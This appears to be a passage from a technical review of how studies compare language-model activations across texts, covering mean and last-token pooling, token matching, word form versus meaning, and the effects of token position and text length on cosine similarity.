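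Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that the added text matters. OLMo3-7B-Think, a weaker model, had higher alignment when it processed Qwen's text than when it processed its own. Alignment in Qwen's activations first rose and then fell as the average took in more of OLMo's text. Wang and colleagues suggest that OLMo's mistakes, such as placing the power station in Ontario, may have caused the fall. When they shuffled the words of the generated text and ran it through the model again, alignment fell but stayed above chance, so part of the signal comes from which words are present, regardless of their order.

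Another experiment suggests that alignment can change without added facts. The researchers put "Let me recall what I know" at the start of a reply, and alignment rose sharply at these words, before the reply mentioned anything about the scene. They interpret this as a shift in the model's internal state towards recalling the subject. A simpler explanation is that the caption may stand out more clearly at those positions because every text has the same tokens there, as with the shared suffix in Christensen and colleagues' experiments. Inserting an equally long phrase unrelated to memory would help to separate the two explanations.

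### Is the benefit an artefact of averaging?

Averages are less noisy than single activations, which might raise a similarity score whether or not the averages contain anything relevant. Wang and colleagues tested for this artefact by adding random noise to each text's average and recalculating the alignment, repeating the process 100 times.

With the correct images, the original averages scored higher than the noisy ones. Shuffling the images among the captions, which removes any real connection, eliminated this advantage. In another test with shuffled images, alignment stayed at the level expected of unrelated data however many generated tokens the average included. Averaging therefore does not create alignment between unrelated data. The correction to CKA was essential because adding noise and shuffling the images each raised the ordinary CKA score.

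The noise test does not establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that different tokens contain complementary information and that combining them gives a fuller picture of the scene. The two-part model would also pass the test, even though every token in that model contains the same information about the topic and averaging only reduces the unrelated local parts.

Captions that describe three different regions of the same image provide better evidence for complementary information, because each contains different information. Combining their averaged activations gave higher alignment with the whole image than using any one of them. Combining three independent replies to the same caption also helped, but either explanation would predict that. Both processes probably contribute when averaging over a single reply.

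Averaging does not help everywhere. Combining activations from different layers was about as good as using the best single layer, but no better.

### Why the studies disagree about prompts

For tokens in the prompt, Wang and colleagues found that the average was only about as good as the best single tokens near the end. Acevedo and colleagues had also averaged over text that the model was reading, and for them the average was far better than the last token. The two experiments differ in several ways:

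| | Translations | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens averaged | 20 near the end of the sentence | The whole prompt |
| Words added to the text | None | An instruction before the caption |
| Layers | All, with the best results in the middle | Final layer in the main comparison |
| Single token used for comparison | Last token before the final punctuation | Best token in the prompt |
| Compared with | The same sentences in another language, pooled in the same way | Image activations, always pooled in the same way |
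| Main score | Information Imbalance | Corrected CKA |

The choice of layer explains part of the low score for prompts. Wang and colleagues found that prompt tokens align best with images at intermediate layers, while generated tokens align well at late ones. Their main comparison therefore puts prompts at a disadvantage. But the choice of layer probably does not explain why averaging failed to help, because in the translation study averages had one of their largest advantages over concatenation at the last layer.

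The instruction may matter more. Because of the causal mask, the activations of "Imagine what it would look like to see:" are the same in every prompt. Let $k$ be the number of these tokens and $c$ their average activation, and let $n$ and $g$ be the corresponding values for the caption. The average over both is

$$\bar{h} = \frac{k\,c + n\,g}{k + n}$$

A nine-token instruction makes up half of the average for a nine-token caption but only a quarter for a 27-token caption. Subtracting the mean over all prompts would fully remove the instruction only if every caption had the same length. Otherwise, captions of similar length will look more alike. Averaging over the full prompt also includes the first token, which may be an attention sink whose vector has a very large norm. The translation study avoided both problems by using only tokens near the end.

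The single tokens used for comparison also differed. Wang and colleagues compared the average with the best position in the prompt, which is harder to beat than the last position. Their template puts a full stop after the caption, so the model can store information about the caption there. Acevedo and colleagues removed that kind of token.

Even within the image study, the claim that averaging does not help with prompts holds only for some measures. For captions, the average was better than the last token on neighbour overlap (0.078 against 0.062) and median rank (12 against 19), but slightly worse on cluster agreement (0.040 against 0.045). Where averaging helped, the gain was still much smaller than in the translation study.

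The remaining difference between the studies is their standard of similarity. Translation changes the order of the words but is meant to preserve everything else, so averaging removes a difference that would otherwise affect the comparison between languages. An image has no word order that could differ from the caption's. Its resemblance to other images may depend mostly on one object that the caption names once, and averaging weakens a feature that appears at only a few tokens. Generated text tends to mention the same object many times, so averaging would weaken that feature less. A single token can also be enough when a feature is easy to detect. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* suggests this may be why the last token did best at identifying environmental content, the easiest of its three tasks.

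Text that a model has only read can still align well with images. Acevedo and colleagues compared photographs with captions in DeepSeek-V3 and found that the Information Imbalance levelled off about 60% of the way through the network. They had joined five people's descriptions of each photograph into one caption, so the later tokens came after several accounts of the same scene. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that repeating a prompt improves its representation, which may be another reason these captions did well. Averaging over the tokens of both kinds of caption without an instruction, at every layer and with the same scores, would show how much each difference matters.

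## What does comparing token by token show?

Last-token and mean pooling give each text a single vector, so neither can show which words make two texts similar. Comparing individual tokens can, but the researcher must first decide how to pair tokens across the two texts. When researchers pair tokens by word, the word's identity usually affects similarity more than its meaning does.

### Ways to match tokens

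The simplest rule compares tokens at the same index, which assumes that the two texts run in step. One extra word is enough to break this assumption. Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2022), in *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings*, give a pair of phrases that differ only in the word "special". Counting each word as one token, index matching compares them as follows:

| Position | Shorter phrase | Longer phrase |
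|---|---|---|
| 0 | representative | special |
| 1 | of | representative |
| 2 | the | of |
| 3 | secretary-general | the |
| 4 | on | secretary-general |
| 5 | (none) | on |

Matching tokens by index pairs no word with its counterpart, although the cosine between BERT's average activations for the two phrases is 0.98. Counting from the end would align this pair, as concatenating the last few tokens does, but an extra word in the middle would still misalign everything before it. Index matching also picks up any similarity that comes from sharing a position. Translations are even harder to align, because languages split into tokens differently. *LinguaMap* (2026) therefore uses mean pooling, arguing that aligning tokens across languages adds noise.

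Matching by word avoids the problem but requires an alignment that shows which words correspond. Burdick and colleagues took theirs from a database of English paraphrases that had been aligned automatically. They sorted word pairs into four groups by whether the words were identical and whether they were aligned, then sampled 2,500 pairs from each group. In BERT, identical aligned words had the highest cosine similarities. Aligned words that differed, mostly synonyms, often scored no higher than unaligned words.

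Cosine similarity varied widely even among single words that human raters had judged to be perfect paraphrases. "Garbage" and "trash" scored 0.96, but "fervor" and "enthusiasm" scored only 0.52. Similarity also varied for punctuation. The aligned commas in "it is important, however," and "however, it should be" scored 0.08, which fits the evidence that punctuation tokens store information about the surrounding text. Most of the phrases were under six words, so these scores may differ in full sentences.

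Word matching also assumes that each token has access to the context that settles its meaning. This is not always true in a decoder, where tokens cannot attend to later ones. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the activation of "bank" reflects only "The bank", so comparing it with "bank" in a sentence about money would not measure the difference between the two meanings.

Best-match comparison scores each token in text A by its most similar token in text B, so the texts don't need to be aligned. Search systems use a version called MaxSim, which adds up these maximum scores instead of averaging them. Only theLARGEST score for each token counts, so a token with ten close matches in B scores the same as if it had only the closest one. Several tokens in A can share the same match, and token order affects the result only through its effect on the activations.

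In a decoder, MaxSim also favours long texts. Because of the causal mask, adding words to the end of B leaves its earlier activations unchanged, so each maximum can only rise or stay the same. Edy, Conti and Macé (2026) tested for this bias in *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics*, using a search task with 56,718 passages. A decoder that used MaxSim wrongly retrieved passages much longer than the relevant ones, while a decoder with one vector per passage showed little such bias. The two models also differ in their training, but the result is consistent with this explanation. Encoders that used MaxSim had a weaker bias, mainly for very short and very long passages. If texts on one topic are longer, that topic could therefore seem to drive similarity.

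Ignoring all but the best match may lose little useful information, at least in models trained for search. Edy and colleagues examined searches in which the right passage did not rank in the top ten. On average, the scores of its other tokens did not consistently indicate that it was the right one.

Huber and Opitz (2026), in *Exploring Dowker Homology for Sentence Similarity*, compare all the tokens of two sentences as two clouds of points. They gradually increase a radius and record when it reaches each token's nearest neighbour in the other sentence, so the method is related to best match. They also track which tokens join into clusters because they are close to the same token in the other sentence. The score is symmetric, unlike MaxSim.

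Huber and Opitz tested the method on 256 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, at every layer of ten encoders. Averaged over layers, cloud scores agreed best with the ratings in two models, second best in another two, and third best, behind max and mean pooling, in five others. Keeping the tokens separate therefore does not always give a better measure of overall meaning.

### Word form against meaning

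Burdick and colleagues' synonyms suggest that the word matters more than what it means, but their groups differ in other ways. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated the two features with matched pairs. They chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different meanings from a collection of mostly 1960s texts in which people had labelled the meanings of words. They then compared sentences in four conditions, illustrated here with the word "plant":

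| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "plant" as a factory in both sentences | "plant" as a factory and as vegetation |
| Different words | "plant" and "works", both as a factory | "plant" and "kick" |

Ait Hou and Hwa took activations at the last token of the target word, from the inner layer of the feed-forward network rather than from the residual stream. In GPT-2 this inner layer has 3,072 dimensions, four times as many as the residual stream.

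The nine models tested ranged from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to Llama-2, with 70 billion. At every layer tested, the average cosine similarity was higher between two uses of the same word with different meanings than between two different words with the same meaning. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the averages over all layers were 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

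To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa divided this gap by the difference between the conditions that share both features and neither. Let $w$ be the amount that sharing a word adds to the cosine and $m$ the amount that sharing a meaning adds. If the two effects simply add up, their ratio is

$$R = \frac{w - m}{w + m} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{w}{m} = \frac{1 + R}{1 - R}$$

An $R$ of 1 means that only the word matters, and an $R$ of 0 means that word and meaning matter equally. The last column in each half of this table applies the second formula to their figures:

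| Model | $R$, first layer | Word effect ÷ meaning effect | $R$, lowest layer score | Word effect ÷ meaning effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 6.5 | 0.29 | 1.8 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 4.9 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 22 | 0.29 | 1.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.91 | 21 | 0.25 | 1.7 |

In the first layer, where the word's embedding has changed little, similarity depends much more on the word than on its meaning. In later layers, the influence of meaning gets considerably closer to that of the word but remains smaller. The change is uneven in some models. In Llama-2-13B, for example, $R$ fell to 0.26 by layer 10, rose to 0.48 at layer 20 and fell again.

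Several features of the design could exaggerate the word's advantage. The word match is exact, but the meaning match is usually approximate because dictionary synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. Only 251 of the 407 words had a usable synonym in the collection. In the decoders, the words that settle the meaning sometimes come after the target token and so can't affect it. That may be one reason $R$ fell more steeply in BERT and ELECTRA, the two encoders. The assumption that the effects add up is also less certain than it looks. The departure from additivity was below 0.04 in every model, but in the largest model the whole difference between pairs sharing neither feature and pairs sharing both was only about 0.09.

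Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the comparison with Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns in three models, and the word again had the larger effect at every layer. In GPT-2, $R$ was even higher with these sentences, falling from 0.98 to 0.57. The attention heads' outputs gave the same ordering of the four conditions.

Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the residual stream must inherit the effect, since it adds up the outputs of attention and the feed-forward networks. That does not strictly follow, because the cosine between two sums also depends on the lengths of the parts and the angles between them. But direct evidence from BERT's activations supports their conclusion. Identical words scored highest in Burdick and colleagues' study, and sharing a word form raised the cosine in Zhou and colleagues' regression.

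The same-word condition's advantage seems to come from relatively few directions. When Ait Hou and Hwa removed 20 directions that separate words from their synonyms, GPT-2's gap between the same-word and same-meaning conditions fell from 0.119 to 0.047. Removing 50 reversed the gap. However, the article also reports that the same-word score rose and the same-meaning score fell, which would have widened the gap, so some of these figures must be wrong.

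### One word with two meanings

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared the same word used with two different meanings, layer by layer, in the residual stream of three decoders with between 117 million and 32 billion parameters. They used about 250 sentence pairs, such as one about a cat chasing a mouse and one about a wireless mouse. The cosine distance between the two uses of a word was greatest in the middle layers and shrank in the late ones, while the next-token predictions grew further apart and differed most at the end of the network.

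A high late-layer cosine between two uses of "mouse" is therefore poor evidence that the model treats them alike. The final predictions had to differ, though, because Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose predictions differed by at least a set amount. The more informative result is that the activations become similar again. Since they used raw cosines, this similarity could come partly from a component that all late activations share.

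To test whether the remaining differences matter, they moved the target word's activation from one sentence into the other at each layer. They report that late-layer activations strongly determined the output. Some of their sentence pairs could not have tested this, such as "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". In a decoder, "bank" has the same activation in both sentences because they differ only after that word, so moving the activation changes nothing.

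### How much one token reveals about another

The choice of token would hardly matter if all the tokens in a text contained much the same information. Acevedo and colleagues measured how much information tokens in the same sentence share. Across many sentences, they calculated the Information Imbalance from the last token's activation to the activation a fixed number of tokens earlier.

In the first layers of DeepSeek-V3, the last token was uninformative about a token only about five places back. Tokens were more informative about one another deeper in the network, especially between 60% and 90% of the way through. These are largely the layers where translations predicted each other well. At these depths, Llama3-8b's tokens were much less informative about one another than DeepSeek-V3's. In both models, tokens in late layers were more strongly linked in English than in Italian.

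A comparison based on one token is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the text in early layers and a better guide in later layers, especially in the larger model. In the two-part model, the part that tokens share grows relative to the local part. But the measurement does not show that the last token has stored what the earlier token contained, because both tokens come after the same opening words, and those words could make sentences neighbours at both positions.

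### Training a model to match tokens

So far, the matching rule has only read activations that already exist. A rule can also shape them if the model trains with it. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* compares three models that started from the same encoder, ModernBERT, and learned to recognize academic authors from the same passages. The passages by other authors came from the same field, so topic could not easily give the answer. Only the way of scoring two passages differed:

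| Scoring rule during training and testing | Same-author passages found in the top 20 | Layer where the study locates authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 12% | 10 |
| Best match between tokens | 49% | 16 |
| Best match between averaged pairs of neighbouring tokens | 50% | 15 |

The weaker score for averaging does not seem to come from missing information. At every layer, probes recovered features such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of function words about equally well from all three models, and just as well from an encoder with no authorship training. When scored with averages, that encoder put 17% of the right passages in the top 20, more than the model trained for authorship with averages. Part of the fourfold gap may therefore reflect poor training rather than a fixed limit of averaging.

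To find where the encoder represents authorship, the researchers ran a passage by a different author through it, replaced the activations at one layer with those from a passage by the right author, and let the remaining layers process the result. The last column of the table gives the first layer at which this replacement restored the correct ranking in more than 75% of cases. The researchers conclude that style becomes causally necessary by the middle layers when activations are averaged, but only in late layers when tokens are matched.

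The training signal could explain this. With averaging, every token receives an equal, small share of each correction, and the encoder has to encode the whole text so that the mean still reflects authorship. With best match, only the tokens selected as best matches receive a correction, so the encoder can keep refining individual tokens until late in the network. Early in training, the token-matching model relied on layers 5 to 10, which the study attributes to simple word matches. It later shifted to deeper layers.

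The layer numbers are less certain than the gap in performance. If the researchers had replaced every token's activation, all later layers would have computed what they compute for the right author's passage, and token matching would have recovered the ranking at every layer. It did not, so some information from the other passage must have remained, and the exact layers depend on the details of the procedure. They also come from only 148 sets of three passages. Restoring a ranking shows that the replaced activations are sufficient, but not that they are necessary.

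Each model was trained with its own scoring rule, so the results show how the rule affects learning. Applying best match to a language model that is already trained would not change its activations or where style is located in them.

### Pooling inside the network

Averaging erases differences between tokens, but a model may not need those differences once it has computed the meaning of a word or phrase. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tested this in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*. At a chosen layer, they pooled all the activations of a word or phrase into a single vector, then let the remaining layers process the shorter sequence. They used models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. In the main task, the models had to name a word from its definition, and the test included only definitions they had answered correctly without pooling.

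These are the losses in accuracy, in percentage points, for pooling at different depths:

| Model | What was pooled, and how | 1% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Words, mean | 25 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Words, mean | 12 | 9 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Phrases, mean | 94 | 90 | 75 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Phrases, last token | 89 | 88 | 40 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Large | Phrases, mean | 90 | 78 | 42 | 24 |
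| GPT-2 Large | Phrases, last token | 91 | 86 | 33 | 2 |

Averaging the pieces of a word does limited damage after the early layers, but averaging a phrase does severe damage well past the middle of the network, which is causal evidence that the models still use token-level detail there. The phrase averages somewhat overstate this reliance, because they probably blend the final token, from which the model predicts its answer, with its neighbours. Keeping only the last token of each phrase leaves the final token intact, so the loss drops to 2 points at the last layer, where no later attention will use the other tokens. At 75% depth the loss is still 33 to 40 points, so the discarded tokens must have mattered.

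The small losses for words call for caution because most words in these definitions were already single tokens, and pooling shortened the text by only about 3% in Qwen and 10% in Llama. Losses in the large models were also not always small. In Llama3-8B, keeping only the last token of each word led to a loss of nearly 100 points in the first layers and 60 points at 75% depth, which seems too much for so few missing tokens.

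Shortening a text in the middle of the computation could harm a model for reasons unrelated to meaning, so Aljaafari and colleagues ran controls on three models after training them on the task. Rescaling the pooled vectors to their original lengths usually made little difference. Grouping tokens at random did much more harm than grouping them by word, so the damage depends on which tokens are pooled together. At 25% depth, accuracy was 24–39% with random groups and 67–92% with words.

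Another control copied each pooled vector back to its original positions, which preserved the length of the text. Accuracy fell to between 3% and 32%. Aljaafari and colleagues take this as evidence that models rely on fine detail at each token. But in GPT-2 Large, pooling words removes only about 3% of the positions, so copying should have left almost everything unchanged, and the drop in accuracy there probably has another cause.

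These experiments show that a model uses differences between tokens, but not how much those differences contribute to cosine similarity.

### The cost of many comparisons

Comparing texts token by token takes much more computation than comparing their pooled activations. A pair of 50-token texts requires 2,500 cosines instead of one, so comparing all pairs among a thousand such texts requires about 1.25 billion for a single layer.

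The larger number of results also makes chance findings likely. A researcher who tests 50 positions at each of 32 layers runs 1,600 tests, and about 80 will have a p-value below 0.05 even if the feature has no effect anywhere. Ait Hou and Hwa corrected their p-values for multiple testing.

More tokens do not provide proportionally more evidence, because tokens from the same text are not independent. Suppose that a study has $n$ texts with $T$ tokens each, and that the scores of any two tokens in the same text have a correlation of $\rho$. A standard formula gives the number of independent scores that would be equally informative about the average:

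$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nT}{1 + (T-1)\rho}$$

With 100 texts of 50 tokens each and a within-text correlation of 0.3, the 5,000 tokens are equivalent to about 318 independent ones. Making the texts longer could never raise this above 333, so adding texts helps much more than adding tokens to each text. The problem is probably worst in the deeper layers, where Acevedo and colleagues found that tokens carry the most information about one another.

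One remedy is to average the scores for each text or word and then estimate the uncertainty by resampling those averages, as Ait Hou and Hwa did with words. Another is a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each text or word its own baseline. Scott and colleagues had measured every pair of sentences at every layer, so for GPT-2 they used a mixed-effects model with a baseline for each pair. For their two larger models, some values were infinite and they switched to a rank-based test that treats all the measurements as independent. This makes the test's p-values harder to trust, even though the pattern across layers was similar in all three models.

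## How does a token's place in the text affect similarity?

The same word can have quite different activations near the start and near the end of a text. Part of an activation may depend only on the token's index, and in a decoder a later token can also attend to more preceding text. When researchers average over tokens, the number of tokens also affects the similarity score. Any of these can make two texts look more or less similar for reasons unrelated to their topic, syntax or style.

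### Splitting an activation into position and context

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, took thousands of passages of the same length and wrote the activation of the token at position $t$ in passage $c$ as

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

At each layer, they calculated the parts from averages:

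- $\mu$ is the average over all tokens of all passages.
- $\text{pos}_t$ is the average over all passages of the activation at position $t$, minus $\mu$.
- $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over all positions in passage $c$, minus $\mu$.
- $\text{resid}_{c,t}$ is whatever remains, including the effect of the particular word.

The context part is the passage's mean-pooled activation after centering. In GPT-2, the cosine between two context parts averaged 0.44 for passages from the same document and 0.10 for passages from different documents.

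To measure the size of the position part, Song and Zhong found the direction along which the position vectors vary most. They then divided the spread along it by the spread of all the centered activations along their own main direction. These are the averages over layers, with ranges for different collections of text:

| Model | How the model encodes position | Relative size of the position part |
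|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Adds a position vector to each embedding | 0.76–0.84 |
| BERT | Adds a position vector to each embedding | 0.76–0.78 |
| BLOOM | Lowers attention between distant tokens | 0.30–0.31 |
| Llama 2 | Rotates vectors inside attention | 0.07–0.21 |

Each spread covers only one direction, so these ratios are not shares of the total variance. They are also averages over layers that differ widely. On web text, GPT-2's ratio stayed above 0.97 up to layer 8, then fell to 0.08 at the last layer. Position could therefore dominate a comparison of activations from GPT-2's middle layers but hardly affect one at the last layer.

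Song and Zhong left out the first token of every passage because it attracts so much attention that it distorts the results. The Llama 2 figures may still reflect a few extreme tokens. On web text, Llama 2's position vectors lay almost entirely along one direction in the early layers measured, and the ratio barely changed from layer to layer. A few very long vectors near the start of the passages could produce that pattern without any gradual change from one position to the next.

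### What each comparison does with position

To see how the position part affects cosine similarity, suppose each centered activation has a position part of length 2, a topic part of length 1 and a local part of length 1, all perpendicular to each other. Suppose also that tokens at the same index have the same position part, while tokens at distant indices have perpendicular position parts.

| What the two texts share | Same index | Distant indices | After subtracting the position part |
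|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Two unrelated texts compared at the same token index have a similarity score four times as high as two texts on the same topic compared at distant indices. Sharing a topic adds 0.17 to the score whether the indices are the same or distant, so a matched-pair design still gives the correct estimate of topic's effect if the same-topic pairs and the unrelated pairs have the same mix of positions.

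Matching tokens by index always gives the scores in the first column. Last-token comparison gives them only when the texts have equal lengths. If all the recipes in a collection have about 50 tokens and all the contracts about 400, two recipes will share a position part as well as a topic, so the topic's effect will look too large. Matching tokens by word lowers the score whenever the word order differs, because it pairs tokens at different indices. In the earlier example of the dog and the cat, "dog" is at position 1 in the active sentence and position 6 in the passive one.

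Mean pooling is safer when all the texts have the same length. Every average then contains the same position part, and subtracting the mean of the collection removes it. If the lengths differ, the averages cover different ranges of positions, and part of the difference remains after centering. The position and context parts are also less separate in some models than in the example. The average cosine between position and context vectors was about 0.05 in GPT-2 but 0.19 to 0.32 in Llama 2.

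### Position in newer models

Like Llama 2, most recent open models use rotary position encoding. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) explains that this encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares but adds nothing to the residual stream. The rotation makes each comparison depend on the distance between two tokens, not on their positions in the text.

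Attention still depends on a token's absolute position because of the causal mask. The attention weights of the token at position $t$ sum to 1 over $t+1$ tokens, so the size of each weight depends on $t$. Ruscio and colleagues measured how much a token's absolute position helps predict attention once the distance between tokens is known. In versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, this contribution fell by a factor of about four from positions 0–4 to positions 5–11, then halved by positions 12–24, and was small after that. They measured attention, not similarity, but the result suggests that absolute position most affects similarity comparisons involving the first 25 or so tokens.

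In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) averaged activations at each token position over 32,000 texts. After the first layer of Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B, only the first few tokens had distinctive averages. In versions of the smaller TinyLlama, later tokens also had distinctive averages by layer 7.

The averages differ because attention is uneven. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output, averaged over many texts, is the mean of what all tokens contribute. If later tokens divided their attention equally, their averages would equal the same mean. But some tokens receive more attention than others, and a later token is more likely to have one of them before it. The average therefore shifts quickly over the first positions and then levels off.

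Dong and colleagues tested whether later tokens depend on the first few for this information by removing the first few tokens' position-specific part from what attention passes on. The position vectors of later tokens then had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 with their original values in Llama 3, 0.54 in Yi and 0.74 in Qwen. Removing the same part from tokens 32 to 256 instead left the similarities above 0.99. Intervening on the first few tokens also ruined Llama 3's and Yi's ability to predict text, perhaps because it disrupted an attention sink, so the test does not isolate the effect of position.

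Other work on rotary models also finds a positional pattern. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) reports that GPT-2's positions trace a helix visible across all six of the main directions it plots, while LLaMa's pattern fades after the first few. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) repeated the same content every 2,048 tokens and found that the cosine similarity between copies fell progressively through the layers. If the copies were all in one text, the later ones also had more context before them, which could account for part of the fall.

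None of these studies gives a relative size for the position part that can be compared with Song and Zhong's figures, which describe models released between 2018 and 2023. One can reasonably expect the position part to be smaller in a rotary model than in GPT-2, but a researcher would have to measure it in the specific model and layer being studied.

### Neighboring tokens resemble each other

Within one text, nearby tokens can have similar activations even when the model has no position encoding. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) trained small decoders on tasks such as addition and reversing a string of digits. For each token, they took pairs of earlier tokens and counted how often the nearer one had the higher cosine similarity with it, which would happen about 50% of the time by chance.

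| Model | Embeddings | After layer 1 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47–49% | 97–99% | 99–100% |
| Trained | 48–58% | 80–95% | 76–85% |

The pattern appears before training because adjacent tokens attend to almost the same words. Suppose each token's activation is the average of the vectors of all the tokens so far, and these vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The cosine between an average over $m$ tokens and an average over a larger number $n$ is $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is 0.95 for 10 and 11 tokens but 0.5 for 10 and 40. In a real transformer, the residual stream also keeps each token's own embedding, which reduces the similarity.

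This effect comes from shared text, so it does not make tokens at the same index in two unrelated texts more similar. Within a text, though, two sentences may look related only because they are close together. The inputs in these experiments had at most 22 tokens, so the effect could be quite different in size in a large language model.

### Positional outlier dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa

Position vectors may also affect cosine similarity in a way that does not depend on where a token is. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) found in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* that dimension 557 had the lowest of the 768 values in 97% of BERT's activations. In RoBERTa, a related encoder, dimension 588 always had the highest value and dimension 77 usually had the lowest.

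The same dimensions stand out in the position vectors that these models add to their embeddings. In BERT, only the vector for the first position has the outlier, but all tokens have it after the first rescaling step. Luo and colleagues suggest that this step, which uses the same weights for every token, spreads the outlier to the other tokens.

A value that nearly all tokens share raises the cosine between any two of them. In RoBERTa, random words from different sentences had an average cosine above 0.5 in every layer after the first. When Luo and colleagues set the outliers to zero, the average dropped close to 0 in both BERT and RoBERTa. The best accuracy in using cosine similarity to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences also rose slightly, from 67.5% to 68.4% in BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% in RoBERTa.

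The evidence that position causes the outliers is weaker than the evidence for their effect on similarity. A RoBERTa model trained without position vectors had no outliers, but it had hardly learned to predict text. Its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the same model with position vectors, so the outliers may have been missing because training failed. Luo and colleagues also trained a probe to predict a token's position and scored each dimension by multiplying its weight in the probe by its value. A dimension with a very large value can score highly even if that value hardly changes between positions.

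### Later tokens have more context

In a decoder, moving a sentence later in a paragraph also gives its tokens more preceding text to attend to. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal notes from Anthropic, examined how this affects the similarity between English texts and their French translations. They measured similarity using learned components of the activations, like those of a sparse autoencoder, rather than cosine. They divided the number of components active in both texts by the number active in at least one. If 300 components are active in both and 600 in at least one, the overlap is 0.5.

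This overlap increased with the length of the text. One possible reason was that components unrelated to meaning, such as those that track position, inflated the score. The other was that the model builds a fuller representation of the content as it processes more text, and this representation is similar in both languages.

To separate these explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first sentences of paired paragraphs with each other, and then did the same with the last sentences. Last sentences are no longer than first sentences on average, so length could not explain a difference between the two comparisons. They then repeated the test with unrelated English and French texts.

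| English and French texts | Which sentences usually overlap more |
|---|---|
| Translations of each other | Last sentences |
| Unrelated | First sentences |

Unrelated last sentences overlapped less than unrelated first ones. If components unrelated to meaning had caused the increase, the last sentences should have overlapped at least as much, so this result favors the fuller representation as the explanation. The effect of shared meaning, measured as the overlap of translations minus the overlap of unrelated texts, therefore grows faster through a paragraph than the overlap of translations alone.

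Context may not explain why unrelated texts overlap more in their first sentences than in their last, though. Opening sentences may be more alike in content, since many introduce a person or a place. They also include the first few tokens, whose distinctive position vectors all texts share. Comparing the same sentence with and without the earlier part of its paragraph would test the effect of context more directly.

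The result is preliminary. Anthropic's team asks readers to treat these notes like early experiments described by a colleague at a lab meeting, and the note gives the direction of the differences but not their average size. Still, two translation studies of the same model could differ, with one that uses single sentences finding a smaller effect of shared meaning than one that uses whole paragraphs.

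### Longer texts have more similar averages

Mean pooling makes length matter even if every token's activation stays the same. In the two-part model, the cosine for two texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens on the same topic is

$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1 + \frac{b^2}{a^2 m}\right)\left(1 + \frac{b^2}{a^2 n}\right)}}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$ as before, this gives:

| Tokens in each text | 5 | 20 | 100 |
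|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Topic therefore seems to have a much larger effect in collections of long texts than in collections of short ones. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive a formula of the same form, but a direction that all texts share replaces the topic. Under their formula, even unrelated texts become more similar as they get longer.

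Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show this in real text. They took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words, cut them to different lengths and averaged the cosine over all pairs of comments:

| Encoder | First 10 words | First 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, not trained to compare sentences | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE, trained to compare sentences | 0.452 | 0.612 |
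| mpnet, trained to compare sentences | between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length | between 0.125 and 0.151 at every length |

The comments and authors are the same at every length, but cutting a comment also removes content and context. For DeBERTa, a formula fitted to the 10-word score would predict about 0.993 at 150 words, well above the actual 0.968. One would expect this gap if the tokens of a comment share something that averaging does not remove.

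An effect of this size can create a false result. Liu had reported that comments by conservative users of one forum became more alike after December 2022, relative to their earlier trend. The increase in similarity was 0.0081, an eighth of the difference between 10 and 150 words in the table. The average comment in this group had shrunk from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Comments seemed to grow more diverse as they got shorter, so when their length stabilized, the end of that trend looked like a move towards uniformity.

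As a check, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from any group or month. The replacements removed all information about who wrote the comments and when, but still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservative and liberal users.

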